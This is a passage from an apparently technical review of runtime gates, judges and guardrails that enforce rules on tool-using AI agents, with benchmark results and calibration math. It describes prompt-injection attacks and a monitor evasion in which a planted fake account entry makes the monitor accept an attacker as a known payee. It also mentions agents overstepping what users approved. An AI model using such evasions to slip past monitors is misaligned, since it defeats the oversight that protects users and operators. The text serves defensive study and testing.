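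The firm should test this on the running system. For each effect it wants to control, it can try to produce the effect through a script, another tool, a second agent and a scheduled job. Any attempt that succeeds without passing through the enforcer reveals a gap.

The enforcer's facts can also go out of date. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes the stored data. If an employee changes the payment method on an order between the check and the refund, the enforcer may approve a refund to the wrong account. In a system with several agents, the record of events may also lag behind the agents, so FORGE delays its decision until the record includes everything that may have influenced the call.

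### Obligations in a session that ends

An agent's session usually ends when the agent finishes its task or reaches a limit on time or steps. A requirement that something "eventually" happen then means that it must happen before the session ends. A gate can enforce some of these requirements, even though it couldn't enforce them on infinite runs.

Suppose the firm's assistant may take ten steps per session and must enter every payment in a ledger before the session ends. Each entry takes one step. Let u be the number of payments not yet in the ledger and r the number of steps left. The assistant can still meet the requirement exactly when u ≤ r. The gate calculates what u and r would be after each proposed step and blocks the step if u would exceed r. A blocked step does not count toward the ten.

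| Step | Proposal | r afterwards | u afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read` | 9 | 0 | allow |
| 2 | pay A | 8 | 1 | allow |
| 3 | pay B | 7 | 2 | allow |
| 4 | `read` | 6 | 2 | allow |
| 5 | pay C | 5 | 3 | allow |
| 6 | `read` | 4 | 3 | allow |
| 7 | pay D | 3 | 4 | refuse |
| 7 | `read` | 3 | 3 | allow |
| 8 | `read` | 2 | 3 | refuse |
| 8 | record A | 2 | 2 | allow |
| 9 | record B | 1 | 1 | allow |
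| 10 | record C | 0 | 0 | allow |

The fourth payment would have left the assistant with four entries to make in three steps. Any prefix after which u exceeds r is bad, and the gate can block the step that would complete it. This depends on the limit, because without it the assistant could always make the missing entries later, and no prefix would be bad. The gate never interferes with a compliant session, because it refuses only steps that would make compliance impossible.

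The gate also needs control over how the session ends. If the assistant stopped after step 6, three payments would be missing from the ledger. The gate can refuse a request to end the session while u is above zero, but it can't make the assistant write the entries, and the software might crash. To guarantee a complete ledger, the gate must be able to write the missing entries itself, even after a crash. Otherwise the only safe choice is to refuse every payment. The firm could avoid the problem by using a single tool that makes the payment and the ledger entry together.

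Counting steps would not be enough for the confirmation rule, because neither the assistant nor the enforcer can produce the bank's confirmation.

Current systems mostly detect unmet obligations when a run ends instead of preventing them. Agent-C checks that a compliant continuation exists but sets no limit on its length, so it would have allowed the fourth payment. If the model tries to finish while an obligation is still open, Agent-C ends the session and marks it as an error. Its proof that whole sessions comply covers only those without this mark. ContrAgent reminds the agent of open obligations before recording them as failures. VIGIL also judges obligations at the end of the run. According to Xiao and colleagues, FORGE's rules can require an earlier event but not a later one.

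The firm can still add the condition u ≤ r as a separate safety rule, because it depends only on past steps and the fixed limit. Any gate that can count and compare the two numbers can enforce it.

A call can also create conflicting obligations, such as a duty to send a report later and a ban on sending anything. No continuation can satisfy both, so the gate should refuse the call. Agent-C's solver can detect this conflict. ContrAgent simplifies its formula after each step and reports a permanent violation only when the formula reduces to "false". Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this can happen after the violation has become unavoidable, so ContrAgent might let such a call through.

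### What the developers' own tests found

The published results below for Agent-C, FORGE, VIGIL and ContrAgent come from each system's developers. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of its three authors work. The AgentSpec figures come from Kamath and colleagues, who wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and used AgentSpec as a baseline for their own system.

Kamath and colleagues used τ-bench, in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a company's policy. They ran 115 retail and 50 airline tasks. For each setting, they also wrote 17 adversarial scenarios in which the customer wants something forbidden. *Conformance* is the share of tasks in which the agent followed the policy. *Utility* is the share in which it both followed the policy and completed the task. *Harm* is the share of adversarial scenarios in which it broke the policy and achieved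 the forbidden goal. The table gives the retail results.

| Model | Enforcer | Conformance, ordinary tasks | Utility, ordinary tasks | Harm, adversarial scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 13.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 29.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 0% |

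Agent-C reached 100 percent conformance and 0 percent harm with all five models in both settings. It allows only calls that its solver accepts, so a working implementation should conform perfectly to its formal rules. The utility results are more informative because they show that enforcement does not have to stop the agent from finishing its work. Agent-C's utility was not always the highest. With Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, it reached 35.8 percent, compared with 38.7 percent for AgentSpec. The 0 percent harm rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because there were only 34 adversarial scenarios. If the true harm rate were 8 percent, 34 independent scenarios would still produce no harm about 6 percent of the time.

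FORGE lowered task completion on one benchmark and raised it on another. In AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 14.1 percent of the time against agents that already repeated the user's request as a defense, and adding FORGE reduced this to 0.9 percent. But it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed from 83.7 to 62.5 percent. On τ²-bench, a later customer-service benchmark, FORGE increased the average success rate of three models from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on retail tasks. This is probably because a mistaken booking or refund already counts as a failure on τ²-bench, so blocking it gives the agent a chance to correct itself.

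Palumbo and colleagues also tested a multi-agent system that assesses drug safety. With instructions alone, its agents accessed data from the US drug regulator without authorization 40 times in 15 trials, but with FORGE they made no unauthorized accesses.

In its main test, on 152 labeled agent runs, VIGIL detected 95.8 percent of the violations, and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct. Li and colleagues then examined 216 runs of published *skills*, which are packages of instructions and tools for agents, and confirmed violations in 34 of them. One came from a defect in how NVIDIA's skills work together, which the maintainer acknowledged. This second study replaced the external programs with stand-ins that only recorded each command, so it did not test whether VIGIL can stop real effects.

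Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with 40 tasks in each of seven areas and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
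| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker model, rules in the prompt blocked only 45 percent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 percent, which is a strong argument for keeping rules outside the model. However, when Xiao and colleagues replayed recordings from 23 models, the same rules caught only about 75 percent of unsafe runs, and only 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the misses to gaps in the rules. If ContrAgent had caught 55 percent of violations in the live test, it would have blocked about 69 percent of forbidden tasks rather than 98, so the two tests evidently measure different things. The 98 percent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of violations that the firm's own rules would catch.

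ContrAgent's AgentDojo results also depend on information that a real deployment may not have. On recorded runs of GPT-4o, it cut the attack success rate from 47.7 to 11.1 percent and would have blocked only one ordinary task that the agent had completed. But its list of legitimate recipients came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions. A variant that lowered the rate to 0.79 percent learned its rules from the same attacks used to test it.

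Compliance figures can also depend heavily on a single rule. On τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 completed 25 to 60 percent of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the area, but it completed none of them all four times without breaking a rule. Nearly all its successful runs broke a rule against writing to the user and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, it completed 19 to 59 percent of tasks all four times with no violations.

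### When the calls don't show the harm

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) examined how much a monitor can detect from recorded calls alone. They wrote five general rules that require approval before an agent deletes something, disables a protection, makes a payment, sends data out or changes a device's settings. They then applied an existing monitor, MonPoly, to recorded runs, without running any agent.

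| Recorded runs | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o | 1,354 of 1,931 (70.1%) |
| Ordinary AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o | 36 of 123 (29.3%) |
| Attack chains in STAC | 347 of 483 (71.8%) |

The AgentDojo recordings contain no approvals, because the user gives only one instruction, at the start. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of call, and a plain list of risky tools would have done the same. A firm whose users can approve actions might get far fewer false alarms. In τ-bench, where agents must ask before making changes, 52.5 percent of recorded runs contain an approval before the change. But τ-bench has no labeled attacks, so it can't show how many the rules would detect.

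STAC is a collection of attacks in which a chain of ordinary-looking calls leads up to a harmful last step. In 136 of its 483 chains, none of the five rules covered the last step, such as changing a calendar entry or a spam filter. A gate can block a harmful combination of permitted calls only if someone has written a rule that covers it. For example, a limit on the total number of names sent might stop an assistant from leaking a customer list one name at a time, but a limit on each message won't.

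Some harm depends on what a text means. On R-Judge, a set of 571 labeled agent records, the five rules flagged 23.6 percent of the unsafe records and 16.3 percent of the safe ones. Many of the unsafe records involve misinformation or bad advice, which leaves no distinctive pattern in the calls. Xiao and colleagues report detecting 87 percent of the unsafe records in the same set, with few false alarms. But they derived their rules from the benchmark's list of risks, and the cases those rules missed also depended on meaning. A firm that needs to judge meaning has to add a content check, which will also make errors.

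Rules can also fail because they rely on text that an outsider can write. Kekatos and colleagues tested a more precise banking rule, which flags a payment only if the payee has never appeared in the account data. Flagging every payment had caused false alarms in 44 percent of ordinary runs and caught 79.2 percent of successful attacks. The more precise rule lowered those figures to 24 and 70 percent. They then added one line, formatted like an account entry and naming the attacker, to the text the agent had read. The monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94 percent of the runs it had previously flagged. The same method worked against a similar rule about email recipients in 99 percent of flagged runs.

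They fixed this by trusting a name only if it came from the answer to a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted lines then had no effect, and detection and false alarms stayed the same. The fix does not protect against an attacker who controls the tool that answers the lookup.

Some of FORGE's airline rules have a similar problem because they take the reason for a cancellation from what the customer tells the agent. These rules ensure that the customer gave an acceptable reason, but the reason may be false. If the airline offers refunds for flights it canceled itself, the enforcer should check the airline's flight records instead.

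## When the enforcer's own judgement can be wrong

Every guarantee so far assumes that the enforcer can determine whether the next action breaks the rule. For the cap, this only takes addition. But suppose the firm's assistant must never email personal data to anyone outside a list of approved recipients. Checking the list is easy, but deciding whether a text contains personal data takes judgement, so the enforcer might use a language model, which researchers call a *judge*, to score each message for personal data from 0 to 100. The gate blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold, such as 70.

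If the judge always gives the same message the same score, the earlier theorems still hold, but they apply to a different rule. The gate perfectly enforces "never send an outsider a message that scores 70 or more". The firm has to measure how closely that rule matches the one it wants.

### Misses and false blocks

The *miss rate* is the share of violating actions that the gate allows. The *false-block rate* is the share of compliant actions that it blocks. A gate with any misses is no longer sound, and one with any false blocks is no longer transparent.

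The two rates have different denominators, which matters when violations are rare. In the earlier calculation, with 10 violations among 10,000 actions, a false-block rate of 2 percent meant that about 95 percent of the enforcer's blocks were mistakes.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both rates for a gate in a widely used coding agent. The gate first runs a fast filter on a tool call. If the filter flags the call, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

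| Gate | False blocks, 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses, 52 real cases of the agent overstepping | Misses, 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the calls that the first has flagged, so it can remove blocks but never add any. This lowers the false-block rate and raises the miss rate. The 17 percent figure rests on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

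People who review actions make mistakes too, so a firm that sends every doubtful action to a person can't assume that the person will catch every dangerous one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous command among their ordinary approval requests. They rejected 13.6 percent of these commands, while the automatic gate blocked 89 percent of them. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. They may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

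### The best attainable trade-off

Suppose the firm's judge gives each message one of three ratings. The *likelihood ratio* of a rating is the fraction of violating messages that receive it divided by the fraction of compliant messages that receive it.

| Rating | Share of violating messages | Share of compliant messages | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 5% | 16 |
| Medium | 15% | 15% | 1 |
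| Low | 5% | 80% | 1/16 |

If the gate blocks only messages rated high, it misses 20 percent of violations and blocks 5 percent of compliant messages. If it also blocks messages rated medium, it misses 5 percent of violations and blocks 20 percent of compliant messages. It can miss exactly 10 percent of violations by blocking every message rated high and a random two-thirds of those rated medium, in which case it blocks 15 percent of compliant messages.

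No other rule based on these ratings has fewer false blocks at that miss rate. Catching one more percentage point of violations adds 1/16 of a point in false blocks among high ratings, 1 point among medium ratings and 16 points among low ratings. The gate should therefore block everything in the rating with the highest ratio of violations caught to false blocks before moving to the next. A rule that blocks in a different order could swap some of its low-ratio blocks for higher-ratio ones, catching just as many violations with fewer false blocks. This is the *Neyman–Pearson lemma*, which Ray applies to gates.

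A threshold on the score is optimal only if higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios, meaning that violations become more likely to receive a score, relative to permitted actions, as the score rises. If a judge returns 50 whenever it can't open an attachment, a 50 may be more suspicious than a 60, in which case the gate should block actions scored 50 before those scored 60.

A judge may get worse when it sees more information, even though the best possible rule can't, because that rule could ignore the extra information. Anthropic found that its judge was worse at recognizing overstepping when it also saw the agent's own messages and the results of tool calls. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest violations but blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for.

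A score may also measure something other than compliance. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) studies a score for how strongly a tool call is influenced by text from outside sources rather than by the user's request, since such influence may reveal an attack. But if a user asks an agent to pay Alice and the agent looks up her account number, outside text influences a payment that the user authorized. In 24 matched cases, moving a required detail from the user's request to a legitimate tool result always made the same authorized action look more like an attack. When the threshold was set so that no authorized action was flagged, the score missed 75 percent of unauthorized actions with one scoring model and 62.5 percent with another.

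### Errors over a whole run

A low miss rate per action can still produce a high miss rate per run. Let β be the miss rate and H the number of steps. If every step is a violation and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)ᴴ.

With β = 1 percent and H = 100, this is about 63 percent. If each step is a violation only with probability q, independently of the others, the chance is

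1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ.

With q = 5 percent, it falls to about 4.9 percent. The firm therefore needs to know how often its assistant attempts violations, and an attacker may make the assistant attempt many more than usual.

False blocks accumulate in the same way. At a false-block rate of 0.4 percent, a run of 200 compliant actions has about a 55 percent chance of at least one false block. If each false block ended the run, more than half of such runs would fail.

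Errors are often not independent. If an assistant keeps trying to send the same message, the judge may give it the same score every time. If each run has 100 violating steps and the judge misses 1 percent of them overall, the chance of at least one miss in a run can range from 1 percent, if the judge misses every violating step in some runs and none in the others, to 100 percent, if it misses exactly one in each run.

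A second judge also helps less when its errors are correlated with the first's. Suppose two judges each miss 10 percent of violations and falsely flag 5 percent of compliant messages, and the gate blocks a message if either judge flags it. If their errors are independent, the gate misses 1 percent of violations and blocks 9.75 percent of compliant messages. But if both judges miss the same violations, the miss rate stays at 10 percent, and the second judge's only effect may be more false blocks.

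### Choosing a threshold from examples

*Conformal calibration* chooses a threshold that keeps the miss rate below a target α, without assuming anything about the shape of the score distribution. In Ray's version, the firm collects n violating messages and has the judge score them. The firm then multiplies n + 1 by α, rounds down to get k, and sets the threshold at the k-th lowest score. With 99 examples and a target of 5 percent, k is 5, so the gate blocks any message that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest example.

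The guarantee requires the examples and the next violating message to be *exchangeable*, which *NL2RCtrl* (2026) defines as having a joint distribution that stays the same when the observations are reordered. The next violation is then equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in a ranking by score. The gate can miss it only if it lands in one of the lowest k places. The probability of this is at most k/(n + 1), which is no more than α.

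With only 15 examples, (n + 1)α is 0.8, which rounds down to zero. No example can serve as the threshold, so the gate blocks everything. This meets the target because nothing gets through, but it makes the assistant useless. The method is this cautious because its general formula, which *CARE* (2026) states in full, counts the next case as an error in advance. Even with no misses among 15 examples, the estimated rate is 1/16, or 6.25 percent.

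A 5 percent target therefore requires at least 19 violating examples, and a target for whole runs can require far more. To keep the chance of a miss in a run of 100 steps below 10 percent, Ray divides the 10 percent by 100. The resulting limit of 0.1 percent per step requires at least 999 examples. Calibrating on whole runs avoids the division and requires at least nine runs, but these must be exchangeable with the runs in which the firm will use the gate.

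The guarantee has other limits:

- It holds on average over possible sets of examples. If 19 examples give a threshold at the lowest score, there is about a 14 percent chance that the true miss rate is above 10 percent, twice the target. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims for a stronger guarantee that keeps the miss rate below the target with high probability over the calibration data.
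- It may cover a different quantity from the one the firm cares about. *CORA* (2026) limits how often an agent proposes a harmful action *and* carries it out. If only 1 percent of proposals are harmful, a gate that allows everything stays within a 1 percent limit. In a synthetic test in *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), one method kept the overall risk at 4.2 percent, but the risk among the cases it acted on was 14.7 percent.
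- An average over all parts of an action can hide failures in the rare but dangerous ones, such as a payment's recipient. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore calibrates each kind of field separately.
- Exchangeability fails if the assistant changes, if the firm gets different customers or if an attacker adapts to the gate. *Conformal decision theory*, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses, controls long-run risk without any assumption about the distribution. But a good long-run average doesn't undo an early mistake that leaks a secret.

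Ray tried calibration with 23 judges on the same 132 items from AgentDojo, counting the 97 user tasks as compliant and the 35 attacker goals as violations. At a target miss rate of 5 percent, every judge blocked everything, because each calibration set held only about half of the 35 violations. At 10 percent, the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of compliant items. At 20 percent, it missed 13.8 percent, but the upper confidence bound was 26.4 percent, too high to confirm that it met the target. The items were short instructions without the history of a run, so these rates are weak evidence of how the judges would do on real tool calls. In a separate test, altered inputs raised the miss rates of most judges.

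### What the agent does after a block

The trade-off between misses and false blocks describes cases where the gate's answer doesn't affect what the agent proposes later. But a blocked agent may try again, choose another route or give up. Tests on runs recorded without a gate can't show which it will do.

Ray proves this with two systems, each of which makes at most two proposals. In the version below, the first proposal has a 20 percent chance of being a violation, and the judge gives every proposal the same score.

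| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| If the gate allows the first proposal | the second complies | the second complies |
| If the gate blocks the first proposal | the second complies | the second is a violation with probability 50% |
| What a gate must block to have no misses | the first proposal | both proposals |
| Expected number of compliant proposals blocked | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3 |

Without a gate, the two systems behave identically and the judge makes the same errors on both. The firm can't tell which system it has from unblocked runs, however many it collects, so it can't calculate what it would lose by using a gate that misses no violations.

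A gate that keeps a record of its own decisions can do better than a fixed threshold. In another of Ray's models, a blocked agent retries once, and the retry always gets a low score. The retry is a violation with probability 60 percent if the blocked proposal scored high, and 2 percent if it scored low. A gate with memory can block the retry in the first case and allow it in the second. To keep the share of unsafe runs at 5 percent, it blocks an average of 0.55 compliant proposals per run, compared with 1.14 for gates that use fixed score thresholds.

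Ray then ran a small open-weight agent, Qwen2.5-7B, on AgentDojo with a gate in place. Each condition had 949 episodes, all with hidden attacker instructions.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| Lighter | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
| Stricter | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The lighter gate's effect on attacks was not statistically significant across the task areas. The stricter gate clearly reduced them, but much of its blocking was unnecessary. In the 560 office-work episodes, no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate still blocked 85 percent of calls there and cut task completion from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

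Ray reran the other 389 episodes and compared each one with and without a gate. 34 attacks succeeded only without the stricter gate, and 5 succeeded only with it. For the lighter gate, the numbers were 29 and 22. Ray takes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate as proof that blocking redirected the agent, but some of them may be ordinary variation between runs. From the first experiment to the second, successful attacks on the same 389 episodes fell from 45 to 38 without a gate and rose from 4 to 9 with the stricter gate. Comparing two sets of runs without a gate, episode by episode, would show how much of the difference comes from chance.

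Independent experiments give better evidence that a block changes what follows. Ahad and colleagues ran 420 executions of 14 tasks with and without AttriGuard. This guardrail tests whether an agent would still propose a call if outside text had less control over the agent. When outside text conflicted with the user's request, the guardrail reduced unauthorized outcomes from 17 of 70 runs to 2 of 70. In 12 of the 13 runs where it blocked an unauthorized proposal, the agent went on to do what the user had authorized. But in all 9 runs where it blocked an authorized proposal, the user did not get the authorized outcome.

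That result was better than a test of the gate alone would have suggested. On a separate set of matched cases, AttriGuard blocked 47.1 percent of authorized actions but only 36.3 percent of unauthorized ones. The live runs also revealed a fault that such a test would miss. After some blocks, the guardrail skipped its usual check on the agent's next calls, and 18 of 168 sensitive calls went through unchecked.

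Live results can also be worse than offline ones. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's *OSGuard* (2026), the best guardrail classified 79.9 percent of 324 single actions correctly. When it supervised an agent on 45 computer tasks, unsafe completions fell only from 37.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks, and safe completions stayed at 62.2 percent. The guardrail made one unsafe run safe and stopped another unsafe run, but it also stopped a run that would have been safe. Feedback explains only part of the gap between offline and live results, because the live tasks were harder to judge, and the guardrail classified only half of the single actions from them correctly.

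The harm from a false block depends on whether the agent can recover. Anthropic reports that its agent usually finds another way after a false block, and that the system turns to a person after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Recovery was less reliable in *TACT-Bench* (2026), where one guard intervened in 24.7 percent of 1,242 harmless episodes. It blocked 175 authorized calls that it later allowed, for example after the agent obtained a confirmation, and 147 that it never allowed. Those 147 calls occurred in 101 episodes, and 100 of those episodes failed.

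Explaining why a call was blocked helps agents recover slightly more often. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), agents met the missing requirement and successfully repeated the call after 9.1 percent of denied actions when the refusal came with a reason, and after 5.5 percent when it did not. According to *MENTOR* (2026), agents may still repeat blocked calls until they run out of steps, so the MENTOR system suggests a specific call that the rules would allow.

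### What a test report must state

Ray proposes a minimum standard for reporting tests of a guardrail. With some additions from the other experiments, a report should state:

1. **What the gate checks.** Give the rule, the conditions that the gate can check exactly, those that a judge estimates, and the data it trusts, such as a clock or a list of recipients.
2. **Both error rates at the threshold in use.** Include the number of cases and the uncertainty. A common summary, the *AUC*, is the chance that a judge scores a random violation above a random compliant item. It isn't enough, because three of Ray's judges had nearly the same AUC but different miss rates when the firm could tolerate few false blocks.
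3. **The basis for any calibrated guarantee.** Describe where the examples came from, why future cases should resemble them, and whether the guarantee covers one action or a whole run. If the threshold blocks everything, the report has to disclose it.
4. **The attacks it covers.** Specify which changes to the judge's input the testers tried and how far the miss rate rose. A few failed attacks don't establish an upper limit.
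5. **Live runs with and without the gate.** Use the same tasks in both conditions, and repeat the runs without the gate to measure ordinary variation. State whether the agent learns that the gate has blocked a call, what explanation it receives and how often it may retry.
6. **The final outcomes.** Report harmful effects, blocks per run and completed tasks separately, and check whether the effect that the user authorized took place. In 18 of Ahad and colleagues' 420 runs, the ordinary measure of task success gave a different answer from that check.
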